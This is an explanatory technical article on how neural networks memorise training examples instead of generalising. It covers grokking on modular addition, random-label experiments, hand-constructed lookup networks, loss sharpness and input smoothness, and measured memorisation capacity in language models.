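# Memorisation shortcuts in neural networks and the smoothing methods meant to prevent them

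## Background: embeddings, training and the loss landscape

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights using examples with known answers, and the aim is for the network to give right answers on inputs outside that set, which researchers call generalising. Large networks often have far more weights than training examples, so a network can get its training examples right by detecting a small detail peculiar to each one and attaching the right answer to that detail, which is useless on other inputs. Several widely used training methods aim to discourage this shortcut, mostly by making the network less sensitive to small changes in its weights or inputs. Researchers disagree about how well these methods work. A toy arithmetic problem is enough to introduce most of the terms needed to follow the disagreement.

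### Adding modulo 97

Addition modulo 97 is ordinary addition that wraps round to 0 at 97, so 50 + 60 is 13. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on tables of such sums, and the task has since become a standard test case. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums and 97 possible answers. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on 1,882 of the sums, a fifth of the table, and tested them on the other 7,527.

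The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing about the symbol for 50 shows that it follows 49. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku, in which the blanks of a table must be filled in from the entries already there. The network represents each symbol by a list of numbers called an embedding, which is 256 numbers long in Manir and Rupa's simplest network. The term also covers lists that represent images, tokens (words or pieces of words) or any other input. The embeddings start random, and training adjusts them along with all the other weights.

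To compute 50 + 60, the network adds the two embeddings number by number and passes the result through two layers, each of which multiplies its input by a grid of weights and then applies a fixed curved function. A final grid of weights produces 97 scores, one for each possible answer, and a standard formula converts these into probabilities.

The training loss measures how wrong those probabilities are, averaged over the training examples. Here it is the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. If the network gives all 97 possible answers equal probability, the right answer, 13, gets 1/97 and the loss is about 4.57. The loss falls to about 0.01 when the probability of 13 is 0.99.

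Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight went up a little. The list of these rates is the gradient, ∇L. Every weight then moves a short way in the direction that reduces the loss:

w_new = w − η∇L(w)

where w stands for all the weights together and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual version, estimates the gradient from a random handful of examples each time. Nothing in the procedure refers to the 7,527 sums held back for testing.

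### Many solutions with the same training loss

Going by the layer sizes that Manir and Rupa give, their simplest network has about 181,000 weights, or roughly 96 for every training sum. When a network has more weights than training examples, many different settings of the weights can fit those examples perfectly but give different outputs on new inputs. This can happen with just two weights and one example. Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and right answer 1. Suppose also that x₁ is a feature that really matters, while x₂ is a mark that appears on this example by chance. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the example perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). On a new input that has the feature but lacks the mark, these three settings output 1, 0 and ½. All three have zero training loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer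 one to another.

The mark x₂ is an identifier, meaning any feature, however small or meaningless, that distinguishes an input from the other training examples. A memorising rule uses identifiers to produce its training answers, and its answers for other inputs are unreliable. A general rule uses structure that many examples share, such as x₁ or the cyclic pattern of addition modulo 97, so it also works on unseen inputs.

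A network with D weights and one output number per example fits N examples perfectly when its weights solve N equations in D unknowns. If D is larger than N, the solutions, if any exist, typically form a surface of D − N dimensions. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that it therefore matters which solution training reaches. Fitting the examples is even easier when the network only has to pick an answer from a list, because the right answer's score only has to be higher than the others.

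Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, or almost exactly. Praturu (2026), in *Regularization*, points out that it is not a fault in itself, because a network that has found the general rule also interpolates. Training accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether a network has learned the rule or memorised the examples. In one of Manir and Rupa's runs, the network had every training sum right by step 1,000 but reached 99% on the held-back sums only at step 33,000, a delayed change known as grokking. For thousands of steps in between, its test accuracy stayed at about 20%. They describe this as near chance, but blind guessing would score about 1%, and 20% is roughly what a pure lookup table would get. This network adds the two embeddings together, so its layers receive exactly the same input for 60 + 50 as for 50 + 60. Storing one sum therefore also stores its mirror image,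 and about a fifth of the held-back sums are mirror images of training sums.

Networks do not always generalise after fitting their training data. When Power and colleagues replaced addition with x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, their networks fitted the training entries but did not generalise within the training time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Regularisation is any addition to training that favours some solutions over others. The most common kind favours a small weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This can be done by adding a multiple of the squared norm to the loss, or by weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The two methods are equivalent for plain gradient descent. In the two-weight example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have norm 1, while (½, ½) has norm 0.71, so this kind of regularisation would favour (½, ½), which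 relies on the identifier for half its answer. Whether the favoured solution is also the general one depends on the data.

### Three things called memorisation

*SoK* (2023), a survey of the subject, observes that researchers have long used the word "memorisation" loosely. At least three different behaviours are called memorisation or shortcuts, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

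A network fits an individual label when it gives the right answer on a training example because it recognises that example. This is why networks can fit even labels that experimenters have assigned at random. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) defined an example's memorisation score as the success rate on that example among many networks trained with it, minus the success rate among many networks trained without it. If networks trained on 50 + 60 always get it right, and networks trained without it get it right 1% of the time, the score is 0.99. If both groups have found the general rule, the score is close to 0. From here on, "memorisation" has this meaning unless otherwise qualified.

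Reciting training text is the best-studied form of memorisation in language models, which are networks that continue a piece of text token by token. The usual test, which *FictionalQA* (2025) follows, gives the model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest word for word. Recitation can be seen as label fitting on a long string of labels, with each next word as the label and the words before it as the identifier. It is narrower than knowing what the passage was about, and *FictionalQA* notes that models very often learn a fact without being able to reproduce any document that contains it.

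Relying on a misleading feature that many examples share is different from memorising individual examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognise cows well in ordinary photographs but fail when the cow is on a beach, because they relied heavily on grass. Grass appears in many of the pictures, so it cannot distinguish one cow from another. A rule based on grass also passes ordinary testing, because held-back photographs from the same collection have grass in them too. It fails only on data that differ systematically from the training set, whereas a memorising rule already fails on held-back examples from the same collection. Geirhos and colleagues reserve the word "shortcut" for rules like the grass one and count memorising rules as overfitting, but many writers use the word more loosely.

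Reliance on a spurious feature and memorisation of individual examples can reinforce each other. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) built an artificial version of telling cows from camels. Each input had a core feature (the animal), a background that matched the animal in 90% of training examples, and, in one version, random noise unique to that example. They scaled up the background signal so that the network would learn it early. Without the noise, the network first used the background, could not fit the exceptions with it, and shifted to the animal. With the noise, it fitted the exceptions by their noise and kept using the background for everything else. The training loss was then close to zero, so little gradient remained to move the weights towards using the animal.

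### Curvature and sharpness

The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of all the weights. With two weights, one can picture it as hills and valleys over a plane, with the solutions at the bottom of the valleys. Methods that look for smooth solutions mostly concern the shape of the valley around the solution, which can be illustrated with a single weight.

Let the loss be L(w) = ½Sw². It is lowest at w = 0, and its second derivative, S, is its curvature. Moving the weight by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.005 if S is 1, and by 0.5 if S is 100. Curvature also affects training, because each step of gradient descent multiplies w by (1 − ηS), where η is the learning rate (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*). With a learning rate of 0.1 and S = 5, the weight halves at every step and converges to the minimum.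 At S = 30 the multiplier is −2, so each step moves the weight to the other side of the minimum and doubles its distance from it. The weight diverges in this way whenever S is greater than 2/η.

With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of weights. Close to the solution, the loss along each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like the one-weight quadratic, with the eigenvalue in place of S. Sharpness is how fast the loss rises when the weights move slightly. Cohen and colleagues define it as the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. Others use the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. A flat solution has low sharpness, but Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, call the trace "flatness", although a large trace means a sharp solution.

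In the earlier example with w₁ and w₂, if the loss is half the squared error, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the line of solutions, where the loss does not change. Both eigenvalues are the same at every point on that line, so sharpness cannot distinguish the general rule from the memorising one. This holds for any linear model with squared error, because the Hessian depends only on the data. In networks with several layers, sharpness varies between solutions, so methods such as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) can favour flatter ones.

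### Smoothness in the weights and smoothness in the inputs

Sharpness describes how the loss changes when the weights change and the data stay fixed. One can also keep the weights fixed and measure how much the output changes when the input does, for instance after a small change to an embedding. Discussions of "smooth" networks often fail to distinguish between these two properties.

Two networks can be equally smooth in the input while the loss is much flatter around one's weights than the other's. For example, a network with two weights in sequence, whose output is a × b × x, can be trained to output 1 when x is 1. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function, so they are equally smooth in the input, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) gives this dependence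 on scaling as a reason not to trust simple measures of flatness.

Cicek and Soatto (2018), in *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning*, found a similar gap in networks of different sizes. They trained three networks, with 1,000, 2,500 and 10,000 units per layer, to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. All three learned the same boundary and gave almost identical outputs. They then moved each network's weights in small steps in the direction that increases the loss. The larger the network, the more steps it took before the loss rose visibly.

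There is a real connection all the same, and Ma and Ying locate it in the first layer. That layer multiplies the input x by a grid of weights W₁, and everything after it receives only the product. A small change in x and a small change in W₁ therefore act on the output by the same route, which gives the inequality

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) × ‖∇f with respect to W₁‖

where f is the output and the bars denote size. In words, sensitivity to the input cannot exceed sensitivity to the first-layer weights times a factor, and the factor is modest so long as those weights are not too large and the input is not too small. At a solution that fits the data exactly under squared error, low sharpness keeps the right-hand side down, so a flat solution should also be fairly smooth in its inputs, at least at the training examples. Ma and Ying did find the two sensitivities closely correlated in trained image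 classifiers. The inequality does not account for that correlation by itself, *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) objects, because the factor in front depends on the weights and the data.

In networks that work on symbols or words, the embeddings are weights as well as inputs to the later layers, so they can be perturbed in two ways. Slightly changing the embedding of 50 for a single sum changes only that sum's input, whereas slightly changing its row in the embedding table changes 256 weights and affects every sum in which 50 appears.

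## How a network can fit data by recognising each example

When the labels in a training set are random, no general rule links them to the inputs. A network that still gets them all right must be telling the examples apart one by one, so training on random labels directly tests whether a network can memorise.

### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran this test on standard image classifiers. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with a class drawn at random and kept the random labels fixed throughout training. The networks, the optimiser and the learning rates stayed as they were for the true labels. With weight decay and other explicit regularisation switched off, four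 networks reached these accuracies:

| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| One layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

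Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The other two networks consist only of fully connected layers. All four fitted the random labels almost perfectly, then scored about 10% on the test images, the same as guessing among ten classes. Random labels increased training time only by a small constant factor.

The result held at a larger scale. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A full-sized Inception network fitted 95.2% of the labels after they were randomised, although nobody had tuned the training for random labels. The network's test accuracy was 0.11%, again about chance.

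Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image differently, or replaced the images with random noise, and the networks still fitted the training set. The loss began to fall sooner on noise than on real photographs with random labels. The researchers suggest that noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to attach an arbitrary label to each. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted both the true and the false ones, and test error climbed steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. The networks evidently learned what regularity was left in the data and memorised the rest.

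Regularisation did little to stop networks fitting random labels. With weight decay at each network's default strength, Inception and the three-layer network still fitted 100% of the random CIFAR-10 labels, and the one-layer network fitted 99.21%. Only AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, Inception fitted 87.81% of the random labels with weight decay and 91.18% with both weight decay and dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. With true labels, however, switching off weight decay, dropout and random alterations of the images cut Inception's ImageNet test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, but most of that loss came from no longer altering the images. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation. Their experiments used default settings, so they don't show what stronger weight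 decay would do.

In one of the regularised runs, Zhang and colleagues trained Inception on random labels and altered every image afresh on each pass, with random flips and rotations of up to 25 degrees. After longer training, accuracy on the altered images reached 99.28%. Whatever the network used to identify each photograph therefore still worked after a new flip and rotation.

### What the experiment ruled out

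Before these results, a common explanation for why large networks generalise was that training can reach only a fairly simple set of functions, despite the number of weights. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why random labels refute this. If the reachable set were simple, classical theory implies that training error and test error would be close. Test error on random labels has to be high, so training error would have to be high too, but it was close to zero.

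The argument can be made precise using Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how flexible a set of functions is. It is computed by giving the training inputs random labels of +1 and −1, finding the function in the set that agrees with them best, and averaging that agreement over many random labellings. A set that can match every labelling scores 1, the maximum, and the resulting guarantee about test error then rules nothing out. Zhang and colleagues' networks apparently score close to 1, yet they generalise well when trained on true labels.

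*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the version of the paper republished in 2021, also concludes that whatever makes networks easy to train cannot be what makes them generalise, because they train easily on random labels too.

Fitting random labels can also give a network weights that help with later training. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), researchers trained image classifiers on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, then on fresh images with either real or new random labels. The first stage sometimes helped the second, but it sometimes hindered it because the later layers had become too specialised.

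The experiments show that ordinary training can find a memorising rule, but not how such a rule works inside the network. Researchers can, however, build some of these rules by hand.

### Sorting the examples along a line

Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with two layers and only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs, where d is the number of values in each input. The construction works equally well on embeddings. Its building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The graph of a ReLU is a hinge, flat up to some point and then rising in a straight line. The whole network computes

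f(x) = w₁ ReLU(a·x − b₁) + w₂ ReLU(a·x − b₂) + … + wₙ ReLU(a·x − bₙ)

Here a is a list of d weights, and a·x, the projection of x onto a, is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of a and x. All n units share the direction a, but each has its own threshold b, where its hinge bends, and its own output weight w. The network therefore has d + 2n weights in total.

The first step is to choose a direction a along which no two examples have the same projection. Almost any random direction will do. The second is to sort the examples by their position along a. One hinge then goes just before the first example and one between each pair of neighbours, so the first example activates one hinge, the second activates two, and so on. The first example's label fixes the output weight w₁, the second label then fixes w₂, and each further label fixes one more weight. There is always a solution, because each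 new hinge has a non-zero effect on its own example and no effect on the earlier ones.

Suppose four examples have projections 0.101, 0.102, 0.305 and 0.306, and their labels are 0, 1, 1 and 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, put the first hinge at 0.100 and each later hinge exactly on the preceding example, at 0.101, 0.102 and 0.305. The four labels then give four equations:

- At 0.101, only the first hinge is active: 0.001w₁ = 0, so w₁ = 0.
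- At 0.102: 0.002w₁ + 0.001w₂ = 1, so w₂ = 1,000.
- At 0.305: 0.205w₁ + 0.204w₂ + 0.203w₃ = 1, so w₃ = −1,000.
- At 0.306: 0.206w₁ + 0.205w₂ + 0.204w₃ + 0.001w₄ = 0, so w₄ = −1,000.

The finished network outputs 0 up to 0.101, climbs to 1 at 0.102, stays at 1 until 0.305, and drops back to 0 at 0.306. Its outputs match all four labels. Beyond the last example the output keeps falling, reaching −94 at 0.4.

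Any function of the projection that is 0 at 0.101 and 1 at 0.102 has to rise by 1 over a distance of 0.001, so a slope of about 1,000 is unavoidable. If a has length 1, moving the first embedding by 0.001 in the direction of a changes the answer from 0 to 1.

Outputs between the examples depend on arbitrary choices in the construction. Placing the hinges halfway between neighbouring examples instead keeps the training loss at zero, but it doubles the steepest slope to 2,000 and raises the output to 204 midway between the second and third examples, which both have the label 1.

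Larger datasets make the crowding much worse. If 1,000 random embeddings of length 1 in 128 dimensions are projected onto one direction, they mostly fall within about 0.1 or 0.2 of zero. Neighbours near the middle are typically about 0.0002 apart, and the closest pair is usually less than a millionth apart, while the embeddings themselves are about 1.4 apart. The extreme slopes therefore come from the projection, which removes nearly all of the distance between embeddings, rather than from memorisation itself.

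### Correcting one example with a spike

Hinges can also store a single exception to a rule that otherwise works. The trick is to build a narrow spike, which is zero everywhere except close to one example. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, uses a classical identity that makes this routine. Any continuous function made of straight pieces equals a straight line plus one hinge at every bend, and each hinge's weight is the change in slope at that bend. A spike of height 1, centred at c and reaching a distance h to either side, has slopes 0, 1/h, −1/h and 0, so its three hinges have weights 1/h, −2/h and 1/h:

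spike(t) = [ReLU(t − c + h) − 2 ReLU(t − c) + ReLU(t − c − h)] / h

Suppose a network has learned a general rule that outputs 0 for the example at 0.305, but the label is 1. With c = 0.305 and h = 0.0005, the three weights are 2,000, −4,000 and 2,000. Adding the spike raises the output at 0.305 by exactly 1. At 0.306 the three hinges contribute 3, −4 and 1, which cancel, as they do at every larger input. The general rule is unchanged outside an interval 0.001 wide.

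A network can follow a general rule and memorise at the same time. In a simple statistical model, each label is a trend plus a random error, and the errors average out because there are far more examples than parameters. A network with enough spare weights can instead store each error separately. It relies on a detail in each input that distinguishes that example from the rest but is too small or too odd to matter for the trend. The network can then respond to that detail with a spike in its output equal to the error. The fitted curve follows the trend closely but jumps away from it at each training point.

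The spike has the same weakness as the sorted line. Shifting the example by 0.0005 along a takes it off its spike, so the memorised correction disappears. The spike also responds to every input whose projection falls in its interval, however different the input is otherwise.

### One neuron for each example

The second kind of lookup uses all the dimensions of the embedding. It works because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to each other. For two vectors of length 1, the overlap a·x is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) derived the distribution of these angles in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*. In d dimensions, the overlaps of random vectors cluster around 0 with a typical size of about 1/√d, and large overlaps become exponentially rare as d grows.

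In 128 dimensions the typical overlap is therefore about 0.09. The largest overlap between a single vector and 999 others is usually about 0.3, and the largest among all of the nearly 500,000 pairs of 1,000 vectors is about 0.4. Each vector's overlap with itself is 1, so there is a wide gap in which to set a threshold.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, describe the resulting network. For each example xᵢ with label yᵢ there is one neuron, which uses the example's own embedding as its weights:

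10 yᵢ ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9)

Each neuron's overlap with its own example is 1, so the ReLU gives 0.1 and the neuron outputs yᵢ. Its overlap with every other training example is well under 0.9, so it outputs 0 on those. Adding up all the neurons therefore gives the right answer on the whole training set, whatever the labels are. This construction doesn't require solving any equations, and the slope is never more than 10.

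With 1,000 vectors in 128 dimensions, the threshold can be lower, which makes the lookup more robust. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, each neuron computes yᵢ ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.7) / 0.3, and a total above 0.5 counts as a 1. If an example's embedding moves by 0.14 in the worst possible direction, its overlap with its own neuron's weights is still at least 0.86, so a label of 1 still produces an output above 0.5. Its overlap with any other neuron's weights rises to at most about 0.54, so the other neurons still output 0 and the answer stays the same. This shift is 140 times as large as the 0.001 shift that made the sorted line fail. The lookup can withstand even larger random noise, because only a little of it points along any one stored embedding.

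The distance between examples limits how much error a lookup can tolerate. Two vectors with an overlap of 0.4 are about 1.1 apart, so if their labels differ, no rule can keep both labels correct when each vector may shift by more than about 0.55. If two embeddings with different labels are only 0.001 apart in the full space, every function that fits both is steep, whether it memorises or not.

The same geometry applies to the modular-addition network from the previous section, at least at the start of training, when its embeddings are random. That network adds its two embeddings, so the inputs for 50 + 60 and 50 + 61 share one embedding and overlap by about 0.5 after rescaling to length 1. The overlap between 50 + 60 and 50 + 50 is about 0.7. Both are below a threshold of 0.9, so a single neuron could still isolate one sum and its mirror image, such as 50 + 60 and 60 + 50.

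A single neuron can correct an error in a system already in use. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016) calculates that in 50 dimensions one flat cut separates a random point from a billion others with a probability of about 0.996. Like the spike, the cut can flag one input that the system gets wrong without affecting the rest. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) proves that the same kind of separation holds for random sets that grow exponentially with the dimension. The 2016 calculation assumes points spread evenly through a ball, but real embeddings are less evenly spread.

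### The price of a smooth lookup

For 1,000 examples in 128 dimensions, the sorted line needs 2,128 weights. The sturdier lookup, with one neuron per example, needs about 130,000 because each neuron has its own 128 weights instead of sharing one direction.

A network can memorise with far fewer neurons. *Memory capacity of neural networks with threshold and ReLU activations* (2020) shows that one neuron can store the labels of roughly d nearly orthogonal examples if its weights are the sum of the examples' vectors, each with a randomly chosen sign. A network can memorise a larger dataset by using one neuron for each batch of about that size.

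Fitting the data with fewer neurons makes the function steeper. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that a two-layer network with k neurons that fits n random labels must have a slope of at least about √(n/k) somewhere. This bound allows a gentle slope for any size of dataset when there is one neuron per example, but requires a slope of at least about √d when there is one per d examples. Shmalo proved the conjecture, up to a logarithmic factor, for ReLU networks with weights of any size. He also built a version of the one-neuron-per-example lookup that uses two ReLUs per example. Its slope stays below 5 for any number of examples, provided the examples overlap little enough. In his numerical checks, the largest measured slope stayed at about 2.65 as the dataset grew from 100 to 800 examples.

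Those results mostly concern random inputs. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) examines how many weights a network needs to memorise any dataset while also giving the same answer throughout a ball around each example. The largest possible radius is half the distance between the two closest examples with different labels. If the radius is a tiny fraction of that maximum, about √N weights are enough for N examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, the same as for memorisation alone. For larger balls, the number of weights needed grows with the radius. When the radius approaches the maximum, some datasets require a first layer with nearly as many neurons as the input has dimensions.

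A network that memorises its training examples need not be sensitive to small changes in the input. A network with too few neurons can memorise random labels only if its output changes steeply as the input changes, but a wide network can memorise them smoothly. Large modern networks have more than enough neurons to do this.

### What happens on new examples

Smoothness around the training examples doesn't help the network on inputs elsewhere. For a new random embedding in 128 dimensions, the largest overlap with the 1,000 stored embeddings will be about 0.3. This is too low to activate any neuron in the lookup, so the network outputs 0 whatever the right answer is.

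Real embeddings have more structure than random ones, so the lookup can label some new inputs correctly. If a new photograph is nearly identical to a stored one, their embeddings may overlap by 0.95, and the lookup will return the stored label. In such cases the lookup acts as a search for the nearest known example, which is often right when similar inputs share a label. If the labels were random, it would be wrong nine times in ten even for nearly identical photographs.

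More training data does not guarantee that a perfect fit will generalise. *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses "memorization" to mean any perfect fit to the training data. It proves that, for almost any source of data whose two classes are some distance apart, a network with close to the minimum number of weights can fit the whole training set and still not generalise. It also gives a method for constructing a perfectly fitting network that does generalise, given enough examples, but this network has many more weights.

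All of these networks are constructed rather than trained, so they show only that such solutions are possible. Gradient descent does not sort the examples along a line, and it need not devote one neuron to each example. Finding out whether trained networks contain anything like these lookups requires looking inside them.

Bubeck and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 10,000 random inputs with random labels and measured the slope at 1,000 new random points. With one neuron per example, the largest slope was roughly constant as the dimension d rose from 10 to 5,000. With ten neurons for every d examples, it grew in proportion to √d, as the conjecture predicts. However, the 1,000 random points could easily have missed a narrow spike around a training example. Shmalo's smaller experiment, with 192 examples in 24 dimensions, also measured the slope at the training points and found a maximum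 of about 5 in networks of three widths. Those networks had fitted the random labels only approximately, and his training method penalised steepness. Training can therefore find a fairly smooth memorising rule when the method favours smoothness.

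## Where and when trained networks store individual examples

The lookups described so far had hand-chosen weights. To see what training produces, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained networks with only two hidden units, so that each network represents an input as a point on a plane.

### From storing examples to storing features

Each input is a list of 10,000 numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent from an example with probability 0.999, so a typical example has about ten features, and the researchers rescaled every example to length 1. The network compresses the input x to two numbers, h, and then tries to rebuild it:

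h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a 2 × 10,000 matrix of weights, which the network uses both to compress x and to reconstruct it as x′, and b is a list of 10,000 thresholds. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′. Because the network compresses 10,000 features into two numbers, it can keep only a little of the information in x.

When the training set was small, the networks stored individual examples. The hidden vectors h of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example, while the columns of the weight matrix W, plotted as one point per feature, formed a messy scatter. With about 5,000 examples or more, the features formed the clean shape instead. Five of the 10,000 features made a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the rest.

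The polygon is a lookup with thresholds, much like the one with a neuron for every example. Suppose that no two training examples share a feature, so each output number belongs to a single example. If the corners lie at distance r from the centre, the overlap of a hidden vector with itself is r², and its overlap with its neighbour's is r² cos(360°/T), where T is the number of examples. The threshold has to cancel the neighbour's overlap, and the remainder has to be 1 for the example to come out at full size:

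r² (1 − cos(360°/T)) = 1

This makes r about 1.2 for 5 examples and 6.8 for 30, so fitting more examples into the same space takes larger weights. In the trained networks, the hidden vectors were longest with about 30 training examples and much shorter with the large training sets.

Between the two regimes neither plot is tidy, and the test loss rises to a peak of about 1.01 before it falls. At that peak, the trained networks did slightly worse than a network that outputs only zeros, which would score 1. Researchers call this pattern double descent. Here it means that adding training data can temporarily make a network worse on new inputs.

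Two outside researchers repeated the work, and the paper includes their comments. Marius Hobbhahn found double descent again with a tenth as many features and with other loss functions. Adam Jermyn found the same three stages, but the middle stage began at about 100 examples instead of 700, features became dominant at 20,000 instead of 5,000, and the test loss reached 5,000. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the differences.

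Jermyn also tested what makes a toy network switch from storing examples to learning features. Strengthening weight decay, which penalises large weights, had no visible effect on when the switch came. This counts against the idea that the network switches because weight decay leaves it too little room for examples. The switch came once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training data, so the network needed more data when features were rarer and less when they were more common. The pattern was less neat in networks with more hidden units.

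Repetition can bring memorisation back in a large dataset. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times, and the network stored that example in place of one of the five features. A rough count explains why. Each feature appears in about 30 examples. Each example has about ten features, so five copies account for about 50 appearances, and the network can cover them all by storing one item. Two or three copies, which account for only 20 or 30 appearances, made no difference.

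### Keys and values

Most language models are transformers. These alternate between attention layers, which pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, and two-layer blocks, which process each position separately. A two-layer block computes

output = ReLU(k₁·x) v₁ + ReLU(k₂·x) v₂ + …

with one term for each neuron. The key k is a list of weights that the neuron compares with the incoming embedding x. The value v is a list that it adds to the output when the key matches. If x combines "capital" and "Peru", a neuron whose key matches that combination can add a value that raises the score of "Lima". The lookup with one neuron per example is the special case in which each key matches a single training example.

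Trained blocks hold many more facts than they have neurons. When small networks have to memorise random labels for pairs of tokens, the number of pairs they can learn grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so the facts must share neurons. One way to do this by hand is to assign each label a group of neurons, with some overlap between groups, and to choose keys so that no neuron in its group fires when that label is right. Any neuron in the group that fires lowers the label's score, so the right label scores exactly zero and a wrong one scores below zero as long as at least one of its neurons fires.

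Weights written this way in 2026 stored about a tenth as many facts as trained weights when 90% accuracy was enough. When perfect accuracy was required, trained weights stored up to about 27 times as many facts, and the gap was still widening as the networks grew. Keeping the hand-written keys but training the output weights reduced the gap to about 3.5-fold. Researchers can therefore describe the general form of this storage, but they cannot yet explain, weight by weight, how trained networks store so many facts.

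### How much fits in a weight

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a model can store in total. The researchers trained models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information, and no token can be predicted from the others. A model that gives a sequence probability p can compress it to −log₂ p bits, and the number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorised. For example, if a trained model gives every token in a sequence a probability of ½, the sequence compresses to 64 bits, so the model has memorised 640 bits.

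As the researchers added sequences, the total that models with 100,000 to 20 million weights memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights could hold about 450 megabytes, or five million of these random sequences.

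Other methods give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found a capacity of about 2 bits per weight for invented facts that each appeared 1,000 times in training. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per weight in an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the main model (here Qwen2.5-1.5B) stays fixed. The training was short, so the adapter's true capacity may be higher. Morris and colleagues' figure is a lower bound too, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

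These rates imply that networks trained on small tasks have a lot of spare capacity. Specifying one of the 97 answers in modular addition takes 6.6 bits, so the answers to the 1,882 training sums in Manir and Rupa's experiment take about 12,400 bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, their network of 181,000 weights could hold about 650,000 bits.

Morris and colleagues found double descent again on real text. Test loss rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, and fell quickly once the data exceeded it. They suggest that a model with no room left to store examples separately has to share information between them, and that this sharing leads to generalisation. But full capacity cannot be a requirement for generalisation, since Manir and Rupa's network found the general rule with about fifty times the space it needed to store its training answers. The switch between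 memorising and generalising in Jermyn's toy networks also depended on how often each feature recurred.

Variety in the data can make a network skip the memorising stage. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) used sequences generated by K different Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can memorise the K chains, work out which one produced a given sequence, and apply that chain's probabilities. It can also estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, a more general method that works for chains outside the training set too. When K was large enough, the networks learned the general method without first memorising the chains.

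### Which tokens serve as identifiers

*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of how language models pick out individual training passages. The researchers counted a token of training text as memorised when the model's top guess for it was right, which also includes tokens the model could have predicted from general knowledge. During training, models got nouns, names and numerals right sooner than verbs and adjectives. The researchers attributed this to names and numbers identifying the passage they appear in.

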